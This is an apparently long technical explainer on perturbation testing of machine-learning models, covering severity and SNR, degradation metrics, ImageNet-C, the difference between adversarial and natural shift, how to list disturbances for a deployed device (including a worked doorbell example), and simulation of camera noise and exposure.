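# Realistic perturbations for testing model robustness in images, speech, ECG and sensor data

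## What a perturbation test measures

Perturbation testing checks whether a machine-learning model still works when its input gets worse in ways that happen in ordinary use. The tester takes data on which the model does well, adds a disturbance such as fog, room echo or mains hum, runs the model again and compares the two scores. A good score on clean (unaltered) test data is a poor guide to the score on disturbed data. For example, *Normalise or condition?* (2026) reports results for drones that take spoken commands. A keyword spotter (a model that listens for a fixed list of words) trained on clean speech got 98.0% of clean words right. It got 61% right when a drone's rotor noise was mixed in at the same power as the speech, and 16% when the noise was about 32 times as powerful as the speech. Given rotor noise without speech, it reported a word every time.

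### Families, severity and degradation

A *perturbation family* is a set of changes to the input that have one physical cause, such as rotor noise, fog or motion blur, and vary in strength. *Severity* is the number that sets the strength. Each test setting therefore combines a family with a severity. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes this pair as $\tau = (c, \ell)$, where $c$ is the type of corruption and $\ell$ is its level. In computer vision, a perturbation that no attacker chose is usually called a "corruption".

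Some severities are just steps on a scale from 1 to 5. Others are physical quantities, and for added noise the usual one is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Power here means the average of the squared sample values. Engineers give the ratio in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR_{dB}} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

| SNR (dB) | Signal power ÷ noise power | Noise power if signal power is 1 |
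|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| −8 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| −15 | 0.03 | 32 |

A lower signal-to-noise ratio means a noisier signal. A difference of ten decibels is a factor of ten in the ratio of signal power to noise power, and three decibels is roughly a factor of two. The definition is the same for a voice, a heartbeat in an ECG or the output of a vibration sensor, but the tester has to state what counts as signal, because when two people talk at once, either voice can be the noise.

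*Degradation* is the loss of performance between clean and perturbed data. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, write it for a perturbation $A$ at severity $s$ as

$$\Delta_{A,s} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{A,s}$$

in percentage points of accuracy. For an error measure the sign turns round, and degradation is the rise. Speech researchers mostly use word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. The 24 speech recognisers in *FFASR* (2026) are nearly tied when the speaker is close to the microphone, all between 3.8% and 5.4% WER. Simulated distance and noise pull them apart. At low SNR two small versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, reach 117% and 137%, which is possible because a model that invents words can make more errors than there were words to get right.

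Degradation can also change which of two systems performs better. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares Google's Gemini, which takes the audio directly, with a two-stage system in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model reads the transcript. Gemini scored 2.0 points higher at judging the sentiment of spoken sentences when the audio was clean, but 5.6 points lower under babble (the sound of many people talking) at 0 dB.

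Severity levels rank the settings within one family of perturbations, but they are not comparable across families. Saxena and colleagues tested nine vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text) on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures. Glass blur at its lowest severity lowered the average score by 8.1 points, while darkening the image at the highest severity lowered it by 1.6. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to align the scales by measuring how far each perturbation changed the pixels, but severity 5 was still often harsher in the newly written families than in the older ones. Even within a family, a stronger setting does not always do more harm, and the mildest glass blur sometimes hurt the models more than stronger settings did.

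### Whether the right answer survives

A drop in accuracy counts against the model only if the original label is still correct for the perturbed input. A perturbation that keeps the label correct is *label-preserving*. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) expresses this condition in terms of probability. The distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, while the distribution of correct labels given an input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same.

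The condition can fail because the perturbation removes the information needed for the task. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of a standard image test because the perturbation often hides the object. In speech, *MSI-Bench* (2026) shows roughly where this limit lies for the task of recovering what a background talker said while someone else speaks in the foreground. When the background talker was 8 dB louder than the foreground, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 62.5% of the answers and human listeners recovered 98.5%, so the gap is a weakness of the model. When the background talker was 8 dB quieter, Gemini recovered 15.6% and humans 15.5%, so a low score mostly reflects what is left in the recording. A model can still be tested at that setting on whether it admits it could not hear. Gemini did so for 44.4% of its misses at the easier setting and only 6.2% at the harder one.

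A perturbation can also change the right answer while leaving the image legible. Saxena and colleagues kept the answer key fixed when they inverted the colours of an image (a drop of 10.1 points on MMBench) and when they mirrored it left to right (6.9 points). But inverting the colours changes the right answer to a question about colour, and mirroring does the same for a question about left and right, so part of those two drops may come from an answer key that is wrong for the altered images. This explanation doesn't apply to mild glass blur, which leaves the right answers unchanged.

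Experiments with people can determine where the limit is. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), 2,000 participants tried to recognise cars in images altered by eight transformations, including frost, defocus blur and JPEG compression. The model is then required to stay reliable within the range of change that people tolerate. Such experiments are slow and expensive, and most tests rely on the designer's judgment instead.

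### Average case, worst case and natural shift

Take a photograph of a bus that a classifier labels correctly. There are three quite different ways to ask whether the classifier is robust.

A tester can render fog over the photograph. The fog does not depend on which classifier is under test, and the question is how well the classifier does on average over the disturbances it will meet. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call this *corruption robustness* and define it as

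$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\, \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big) \big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and $(x, y)$ is an image and its correct label, drawn from the ordinary data $\mathcal{D}$. The function $c$ is one corruption from the set $C$, and its probability $\mathbb{P}_C(c)$ is meant to approximate how often it occurs in the real world. The inner part is the classifier's accuracy under one corruption. The outer part averages these accuracies over all the corruptions, weighted by $\mathbb{P}_C(c)$.

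Corruption robustness can depend heavily on the weight given to each type of corruption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of a roadside camera's disturbed images is foggy and the other nine have motion blur, and that the model is right 50% of the time in fog and 80% of the time in blur. Its corruption robustness is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 80 = 77%. With equal weights it would be 65%. Hendrycks and Dietterich had no frequencies for the world at large, and their benchmark's summary score, mean Corruption Error, weights all its corruption types equally. Someone testing for a known site can improve on this by weighting each corruption by how often it occurs there.

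An attacker would go about it differently, and look for whatever small change makes this particular classifier call the bus something else. Such a change is an *adversarial perturbation*, and the matching measure is a worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big)$$

The change $\delta$ may be anything at all as long as its size stays under a small budget $b$. (Read literally, the formula looks for one $\delta$ to spoil every image. Attacks usually compute a fresh one per image, which puts the minimum inside the probability.) *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a fast recipe:

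$$\eta = \epsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss that training tries to minimize, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the model more wrong. Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction, and the bus looks unchanged to a person. One network of the time misclassified 89.4% of images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The perturbation depends on $\theta$, the parameters of the model under attack, so it differs between models. A worst-case result is the right measure when someone gains from the system's failure, but it is a poor estimate of performance in ordinary conditions such as rain, because weather and lens wear don't follow the model's gradient.

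The third way is to take new photographs, for example of other buses on a foggy morning with a different phone. This is *natural shift*, a difference between training and test data that arose in the world. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the dataset contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. One of their natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a second collection of test photographs for the same classes as ImageNet.

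Natural shift is the closest of the three to what users will encounter, and the most expensive to test. *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for the image perturbation toolkit NRTK, calls diverse real data covering the whole expected range the gold standard, but notes that collecting it all is prohibitively expensive and sometimes impossible. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes that synthetic corruptions are cheaper. They are only a substitute for natural shift, however, and in the 2020 comparison by Taori and colleagues, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural shift.

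All three kinds also exist for speech. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) combines 114 digital perturbations, including environmental noise and adversarial attacks, with real recordings of accented speakers and conversations.

### ImageNet-C, the design that later tests copied

Hendrycks and Dietterich turned their formula into a dataset, ImageNet-C. As a measure of the newest models it is now history, but its layout is still the common one. It has 15 corruption types in four groups:

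| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 settings. ImageNet-C applies each setting to the ImageNet validation images, which the models did not train on. Where possible, the corruption also varies within a severity, so that every image gets its own fog cloud, for example. The types are not completely separate, because ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage.

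The dataset's rule was that nobody should train on its 15 corruption types, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. For tuning, the designers supplied one extra type per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

Training on web-scale data has made that rule hard to keep. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a very large collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with the same defects. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION, and their own new test is about 70. A high score on ImageNet-C may now mean only that the model was trained on many blurred images. Researchers who want to know how models cope with something new can therefore no longer rely on it. The test that Li and colleagues propose suits this purpose because it uses distortions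 chosen for their rarity, such as mosaics of small pictures and pasted stickers. For an operator who wants to know whether a camera system works in fog, earlier training on foggy images is an advantage, and measuring how much performance degrades in fog is still useful.

Researchers have since applied the layout of types and severities to newer models. Saxena and colleagues expanded it to 49 types and 133 settings for vision-language models. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) uses 20 types, most with severities from 1 to 5. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* takes four of the original corruptions directly from the distributed files and adds six that imitate sensor and transmission faults.

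### How a perturbation test names a cause

In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on nine crashes of Tesla cars, one of them fatal, that happened in reduced visibility with the company's camera-only driving system engaged. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the system failed to detect glare or airborne obscurants that impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. In some of the crashes it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Nine crashes are enough to raise concern, but they are too few, and differ in too many ways at once, to show how much of the problem is due to glare and how much to fog or dust.

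In its next letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for a different kind of figure, the greatest distance at which the system detects an object. It requested this distance for clear, well-lit conditions and separately for fog, smoke and glare, along with the density of the fog where known. In a perturbation test, the clear conditions would be the clean baseline, fog, smoke and glare would be the perturbation families, and fog density would be a measure of severity.

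Collecting more real data does not solve this problem. Foggy photographs also tend to show more headlights and fewer pedestrians than clear ones, and may come from a different season. If accuracy is lower on the foggy set, the fog or any of these other differences could be the reason. Taori and colleagues note that natural variations have no precise definition because nobody created them. In a perturbation test, researchers create the variation, so they can define it precisely. *MSI-Bench* remixed the same 96 recordings at seven SNRs and kept the voices, words and questions constant. Only the balance of the two voices changes between levels, so that must be what lowers the score.

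A perturbation test identifies which disturbances harm a model's performance, but the mechanism inside the model remains a guess. Saxena and colleagues found that glass blur and resampling do far more harm than noise or compression, and hypothesize that the cause is the way these models cut an image into patches. The NRTK documentation warns that the combined effect of two disturbances may differ from the sum of their separate effects, so a system that tolerates dusk and rain separately may still fail in rain at dusk. Because a simulated disturbance only approximates the real one, the documentation also advises testers to present a drop in performance as a sign of potential sensitivity, and to collect real data for the conditions where the drop was large.

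## Listing the disturbances a deployed system will meet

It is safer to list perturbation families from the operating conditions, meaning the places, devices, users and environments in which the system has to work, before looking for software. A tester who takes the families from what a toolkit offers will leave gaps. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists 20 conditions that degrade vision systems in use, but names a ready-made NRTK perturbation for only eight of them. The other twelve include glare, lens dirt, the switch to night mode, compression errors and dropped frames.

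### Following the signal from subject to model

A signal starts at a subject, such as a face, a heart or a machine bearing, and crosses the surroundings to a sensor. A converter turns it into numbers, software processes them, and a link carries them to the model. At each of these six stages, the tester lists each thing that can vary under the operating conditions as a candidate family of perturbations.

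Each disturbance goes on the list at the stage where it first arises. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, uses this rule to list hazards for camera systems, from the light source to the algorithm. The rule separates causes that look alike in the data. For example, a picture of a visitor may be blurred because the visitor moved, wind shook the camera or the lens was out of focus. Each cause produces a different blur and needs a different remedy.

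To make the question "What can vary?" more specific, Zendel and colleagues borrowed hazard and operability analysis from industrial safety. The analyst combines one property of one stage with each of a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "less", "other than" and "temporal periodic". For the contact between an ECG electrode and the skin, "no" could mean an electrode that has fallen off, "less" a dried-out one, "other than" two swapped cables, and "temporal periodic" a contact that loosens at every step. For cameras, 52 properties and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some had several meanings and others none, and the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year. A small team with one device can find many of the disturbances with just the seven basic guide words.

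There is some evidence that the hazards on such a list are real difficulties. Six programs for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras, performed clearly worse on the listed hazards than on average. Those programs were conventional, however, and *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) points out that neither this work nor its later extension to lidar (laser distance scanning) measured the effect on deep-learning object detectors.

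Going through the chain step by step describes one device on one day. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) helps extend the list to other units and later years. It sorts the causes of camera degradation into manufacturing differences, ageing, usage, environment, and interactions with the rest of the system, such as a curved windscreen or an unstable power supply. It leaves out causes that affect only the frame rate or drop frames, because the content of each image stays the same. That is reasonable for a model that judges single images, but a model that tracks moving objects depends on the timing of the frames.

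Weather should take up less of the list than it usually does. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that public datasets of difficult driving conditions are mostly about weather. In their toolkit, 13 of the 41 camera routines imitate environmental causes. The other 28 cover hardware, calibration and software faults, and combinations of causes.

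For four common kinds of device, the procedure gives a starting list like this:

| Stage | Camera | Speech recogniser | ECG recorder | IoT sensor (temperature or vibration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | movement, unfamiliar viewpoint, partly hidden object | accent, age, speaking rate, distance | heart rate, body build, breathing, tense muscles | machine load, speed and wear |
| Surroundings | fog, rain, low sun, shadow, darkness | other voices, traffic, wind, room echo | mains wiring, nearby equipment | heat, moisture, vibration from the next machine |
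| Sensor | drops or dirt on the lens, poor focus, dead pixels | blocked opening, different microphone, handling noise | dry, loose or swapped electrodes | offset, drift, stuck value, loose mounting |
| Conversion to digital | noise at high gain, burnt-out highlights | clipping, low sampling rate | clipping, low sampling rate, coarse steps | clipping, coarse steps, wrong scale factor |
| Processing | colour errors, failed noise reduction | noise suppression, automatic volume control | filters that reshape the trace | changed averaging interval, wrong units after an update |
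| Transmission | compression errors, frozen or missing frames | speech compression, lost packets | gaps in the wireless link | gaps, late or repeated readings, wrong timestamps |

### Sources for the list

Incident logs record what has already gone wrong, and maintenance logs record how often someone had to clean a lens or replace an electrode, but both omit failures that nobody noticed. Field recordings reveal some of these, along with how frequent and how strong each disturbance is, but only for the sites and seasons recorded. Domain experts can add conditions too rare to appear in a few weeks of recordings, but their lists are also incomplete. For example, the expert-based camera list that Shahbeigi and colleagues start from omits reflections that make ghost objects appear.

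Technical standards are another source. For road vehicles, the relevant one is ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken, for example because a camera cannot see far enough in the current conditions. Its central term is the *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a driving scenario that makes the system react hazardously. Clause 7 covers finding potential triggering conditions, including those related to sensors, and judging whether the system responds to them acceptably. Clause 8 covers changes that reduce the risk, such as restricting the function or handing control back to the driver. Later clauses cover tests on known and unknown scenarios and observation after the vehicle is on sale.

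ISO 21448 leaves open much of the method for identifying triggering conditions. Xing, Jia and colleagues found no comprehensive, systematic method and proposed one in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (2022). In *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), Wan still saw no mature method. ISO 21448 also excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning vehicle electronics. Possenti and colleagues assign rain and fog to ISO 21448, and worn hardware, miscalibration and software errors mainly to ISO 26262. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both standards, so a tester using only one will miss part of the chain of causes.

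The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, but ISO has marked it for revision. Work on the new edition began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO's project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists the edition as a newly registered project, an early stage.

The EU AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples. Article 15 does not specify which disturbances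 to test, how severe they should be or what result counts as a pass. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but in the meantime providers have to choose the disturbances and justify their choice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions.

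The duty does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose) can presume it complies with the requirement that the standard covers. The only harmonised standard for high-risk systems published by October 2026 covers quality management, so providers do not yet have one for testing robustness.

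### Which candidates to admit

The list will be far too long to test in full. A candidate should become a family in the test only if it passes four tests:

1. It occurs in use, at this site or on this kind of device.
2. It leaves the correct answer unchanged, or changes it in a known way.
3. The tester can measure its strength.
4. It adds something that the families already admitted do not.

The second test also allows some changes that alter the label. If a tester plays an ECG 10% faster, a heart rate of 60 beats per minute becomes 66, and the tester can score the model against the new figure. The third test is hard to apply to faults that are either present or absent. Possenti and colleagues assign no severity to a camera that has silently stopped sending new images, but they do control how many frames in a row the fault lasts, and that duration can serve as its severity. A lasting on/off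 condition such as night mode is easier to treat as a second baseline, with the other families tested in both modes.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* narrowed 50 image transformations from two software packages to eight for its experiments with people. It first kept the 45 that matched a hazard in the CV-HAZOP list, then the 31 of those whose strength could vary continuously, and finally one transformation per hazard entry.

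Two of these steps are weaker than the tests above. A match in a general hazard list shows that a disturbance could affect some camera, not that it occurs on the camera under test. Two transformations under the same hazard entry may also harm a model in different ways, so measuring the overlap between families is better than inferring it from the list. The researchers also removed every hazard that involves time, because changing a single image cannot imitate it, but a list for a video system should include those hazards.

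### Formula, recorded noise or new recording

There are three ways to produce a family once it is on the list.

| Way | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | any strength, exactly repeatable | depends on the formula and its settings | lowest, mostly computing time |
| Mixing in recorded noise | exact SNR, but only the noises in the collection | real noise, but the subject does not react to it | moderate, a noise collection or some days of recording |
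| New recording under the condition | weakest, since other things change too | highest, for the sites and devices recorded | highest, with people, equipment, labelling and waiting for the weather |

A formula can contain real physics and still be uncalibrated. For fog in lidar data, Possenti and colleagues reduce the strength of each laser echo to a fraction $e^{-2\sigma r}$, where $r$ is the distance to the object and $\sigma$ is the share of light that the fog removes per metre. The factor of two is there because the light travels out and back. They tie $\sigma$ to the visibility $V$, the distance at which contrast has fallen to 2%:

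$$V = \frac{3.912}{\sigma}$$

With a visibility of 100 metres, $\sigma$ is 0.039 per metre, and an echo from 25 metres away keeps 14% of its strength. The relation is used only to put the severity levels in order. Nobody has yet compared those levels with real recordings in rain or snow, or with damaged sensors.

Mixing works when the disturbance adds to the signal, as traffic noise adds to speech and mains hum to an ECG. It can't reproduce the signal loss from a loose electrode. Even when the disturbance is additive, speech recorded in a quiet room and mixed with street noise doesn't quite match what a microphone would pick up in the street, because people speak louder and differently there. A real microphone may also overload, so the tester has to clip the mixed signal at the converter's limit.

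A new recording avoids both problems but gives the tester much less control. The tester can recover some of that control by recording in pairs, such as photographing the same scene with a dry and then a wet lens, or playing the same sentences through a loudspeaker on a quiet and a windy day. Few teams have the resources to do this for every family of disturbances.

### A doorbell with a camera and a microphone

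Consider an invented doorbell that hangs in an open porch all year. Its camera model answers "person", "no person" or "view blocked", and a speech recogniser turns what the visitor says into a message for the owner. Visitors stand within two metres. The doorbell sends pictures and sound over the home Wi-Fi to both models. A first version of its list could look like this:

| Stage | Disturbance | Measure of strength | How to produce it |
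|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | visitor partly outside the picture | share of the body visible | formula (cropping) |
| Surroundings | low sun behind the visitor | brightness of background ÷ brightness of face | new recording |
| Surroundings | traffic noise | SNR | mixing |
| Sensor | drops or dirt on the lens | share of the lens covered | formula, checked against a wet lens |
| Sensor | water in the microphone opening | loss of level in dB | new recording |
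| Conversion to digital | image noise at night | sensor gain | formula |
| Conversion to digital | clipped speech from someone very close | share of samples at the limit | formula |
| Processing | noise suppression that removes quiet words | suppression in dB | the doorbell's own software |
| Transmission | frozen picture | duration in seconds | formula (repeating a frame) |
| Transmission | lost sound packets | share of packets lost | formula |

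Testing for low sun requires a new recording because the camera has already lost the detail in a face that is too dark, and the camera may set a different exposure when the sun is in the picture. Lens dirt changes the correct output in a known way. Once dirt covers the whole lens, the correct output is "view blocked", and "no person" counts as an error.

Fog between the camera and the visitor is one of two plausible candidates left off the list. Even when visibility is only 50 metres, the contrast at 1.5 metres is still $e^{-3.912 \times 1.5/50}$, or 89%, of its clear-air value. Mild settings of other families already include this slight loss of contrast, so fog fails the fourth test. Fog would belong on the list if the doorbell also had to detect people at a gate 20 metres away, where the contrast would be down to 21%. Glare from fog droplets close to the lens would also belong there if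 the doorbell had its own night lamp.

The other candidate is two visitors talking at once, equally loudly. This happens often enough, and the tester can set the SNR exactly, but the specification doesn't define whose words belong in the message. Without a correct transcript, the tester can't score the output, so the candidate fails the second test. The tester can reconsider it if the product owner decides, for example, that the message should contain both voices.

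Rain appears in the table under both lens and microphone, and it also makes noise. This matters if the designers rely on sound to compensate for a poor picture, because rain can degrade both at once. Possenti and colleagues warn that systems that combine sensors are often built on the assumption that disturbances are independent. The tester should therefore also test the doorbell with a wet lens, a wet microphone and rain noise together.

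## Camera noise, exposure and lighting

A formula can generate realistic noise for the doorbell camera's night images only if it models what happens inside the camera.

### From light to file

Each pixel in a camera's sensor converts some of the photons that reach it into electrons. Even under steady light, the number of electrons varies by chance from one picture to the next, which is called *shot noise*. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, model the noise that the rest of the sensor adds before the values reach the raw file, which is the sensor's unprocessed output. Software in the camera then turns the raw file into a viewable picture. Jaroensri, Biscarrat and colleagues (2019) simulate this processing in *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation*.

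| Step | What happens to the noise |
|---|---|
| Photons arrive | shot noise appears |
| Sensor readout | the electronics add read noise, horizontal bands and, in near darkness, a colour cast |
| Gain | signal and noise grow together |
| Conversion to digital | rounding adds a small error, and values above the limit clip |
| Demosaicing (estimating the two colours that each pixel did not measure from its neighbours) | noise spreads to neighbouring pixels and forms long grains |
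| Denoising | fine grain disappears along with some fine detail |
| Tone curve | noise grows in the shadows and shrinks in the highlights |
| JPEG compression | fine grain changes again, and block edges may appear |

### How noise depends on light

Suppose that a pixel collects $S$ electrons on average and that the read noise has a standard deviation of $r$ electrons. The variance of shot noise equals the signal, and the two kinds of noise are independent, so their variances add:

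$$\sigma^2 = S + r^2 \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S + r^2}}$$

With a read noise of 5 electrons, a pixel at 100 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100/√125, or about 8.9. At 10 electrons the ratio is 10/√35, or about 1.7. Squaring these amplitude ratios gives power ratios of 80 and 2.9, or 19 dB and 4.6 dB. Reducing the light to a tenth therefore lowers this pixel's signal-to-noise ratio by about 14 dB, compared with 10 dB for a sensor without read noise.

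A raw file stores $x = KS$, where $K$ is the gain, so the variance in the file's units is $Kx + K^2r^2$, which rises linearly with brightness. A tester can measure a camera by photographing an evenly lit grey card at several brightness levels, subtracting the black level and plotting the variance against brightness. The slope of the line is the gain, and the intercept gives the read noise. *Learnability Enhancement for Low-light Raw Denoising* (2022) uses this approach, known as the photon transfer method, to estimate gain and shot noise. The tester has to repeat the measurement for each gain setting.

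The two-term model is least accurate in near darkness. Wei and colleagues found that real read noise has more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution and an average that differs between colours. They added both effects and the horizontal bands to their model, then fitted it to individual cameras. On real dark photographs, a denoising network trained only on their simulated noise did about as well as one trained on real noisy and clean pairs, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that calibrated noise can substitute for real noise in raw data.

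### Why constant noise is a poor stand-in for low light

Many tests, including ImageNet-C, add Gaussian noise of constant strength to finished images. The table shows what this misses for an invented camera with a read noise of 5 electrons, pixels that clip at 2,000 electrons, and a tone curve that raises relative brightness to the power 1/2.2.

| Electrons | Noise in electrons | Signal ÷ noise | Brightness in the finished file (0–255) | Noise in the finished file |
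|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 23 | about 6 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 65 | about 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 31 | 186 | about 2.7 |

Noise grows with brightness in the raw data, but it is strongest in the shadows of the finished file because the tone curve stretches the dark values. Noise of constant strength can match one row of the table but not all three.

Constant Gaussian noise also differs in texture from real camera noise. Jaroensri and colleagues trained one denoising network on constant Gaussian noise, another on noise that varied with brightness, and a third on the output of their full camera simulation. They tested all three on JPEG pictures from real phones, scoring them by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how close a picture is to a clean reference. The noisy iPhone 8 pictures started at 32.4 dB. The first network left them at 32.3 dB, the second raised them to 32.6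 and the third to 35.2. Varying the noise with brightness therefore helped little without the camera's processing steps, and the benefit of the simulation fell markedly when it left out demosaicing or denoising. The experiment shows that training only on Gaussian noise didn't prepare a denoiser for real phone noise, but it doesn't show how far off a classifier's score would be if it were tested with constant noise.

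A better simulation follows the order of events in the camera:

1. Start from a raw photograph taken in good light. If only a finished picture exists, undo the processing approximately, as *Practical Blind Image Denoising via Swin-Conv-UNet and Data Synthesis* (2022) does.
2. Divide the values by the reduction in light.
3. Add shot noise, read noise and horizontal bands, using values measured on the camera.
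4. Apply the gain, clip and round.
5. Run the camera's own processing, or the closest available imitation.

*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) and the robot-control study *RawVLA* (2026) both simulate low light by reducing the light before adding noise. Adding the noise first would produce a dark but clean picture, because dimming the image would shrink the noise too. Resizing also changes the noise, so a tester should add it at the camera's full resolution before shrinking the picture to the model's input size.

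### Exposure

Three camera settings control how bright a picture is, and each has a side effect:

- **ISO**, named after the standards body, sets the gain. A higher ISO brightens the picture without collecting more light, so the noise becomes more visible.
- **Shutter speed** sets how long the sensor collects light. A visitor who walks past the doorbell at 1.5 metres per second moves 2.5 cm in 1/60 of a second, but 37.5 cm in a quarter of a second, which is a smear.
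- **Aperture** is the size of the lens opening. A wide opening lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.

Two pictures of the same porch can therefore be equally bright while one is noisy and the other blurred. Changing the brightness of a finished file adds neither noise nor blur, and it can't recover clipped detail. If two patches of sky should have had the values 300 and 400 on a scale that ends at 255, both are stored as 255, and halving the brightness makes both about 128. The small loss that Saxena and colleagues measured when they darkened finished images is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would do at night.

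*RawVLA* separates the effect of changed brightness from the effect of lost information. Its exposure test changes the light in 12 steps, from 8 stops darker to 4 stops brighter (a stop is a factor of two), before the values are clipped and rounded to 10 bits. One version leaves the picture dark or bright, while the other restores the original brightness in software, so any remaining loss of performance comes from information that clipping or rounding destroyed. At 8 stops darker, for example, a range of 1,023 steps shrinks to about four.

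### Lens faults and damaged sensors

Raw data is also the right place to simulate many lens faults, because they affect the light before the camera processes it. In *RAW-Adapter*, Cui, Yang and Harada (2025) introduce a benchmark of 17 disturbances made in raw data. They simulate flare, the stray light that a bright source scatters inside a lens, by adding one of ten flare patterns to the picture. They simulate vignetting by darkening the picture's edges, and chromatic aberration by distorting the red, green and blue channels by slightly different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes around objects. They also add black lines and white dots to imitate an ageing sensor.

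The table gives results for two models that took raw data as input and were trained only on normal pictures. One detects objects, and its score is mean average precision. The other labels every pixel, and its score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Both scores are percentages.

| Disturbance | Finding objects | Labelling pixels |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.7 | 57.6 |
| vignetting | 87.5 | 56.2 |
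| overexposure | 80.5 | 54.9 |
| sensor noise | 82.9 | 32.4 |
| damaged sensor | 80.6 | 34.4 |
| chromatic aberration | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| low light | 74.9 | 29.7 |
| flare | 44.4 | 22.0 |
| low light and flare | 17.5 | 6.1 |

Sensor noise lowered the object detector's score by 5 points and the segmentation model's by 25. The two models worked on pictures from different cameras, so the difference in task may not be the only reason, but a disturbance that is harmless to one model may still harm another. Low light and flare together lowered the object detector's score by 70 points, more than the 56-point total of their separate effects. Part of the reason is that the formula dims the scene to between 5% and 40% of its brightness but leaves the flare at full strength, much as headlights stay bright in a dark scene at night.

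Cui and colleagues took the strength of several of these faults from earlier simulations, so the ranking of the rows depends on those choices. The overexposure formula has no clipping step. A tester who reuses it should add one, because clipping causes much of the harm from overexposure.

### Photographs taken under controlled settings

The alternative to simulation is to change the settings on a real camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES this way. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) used prints instead for ImageNet-ES Diverse, because a screen's own light hides much of the effect of the room's lighting.

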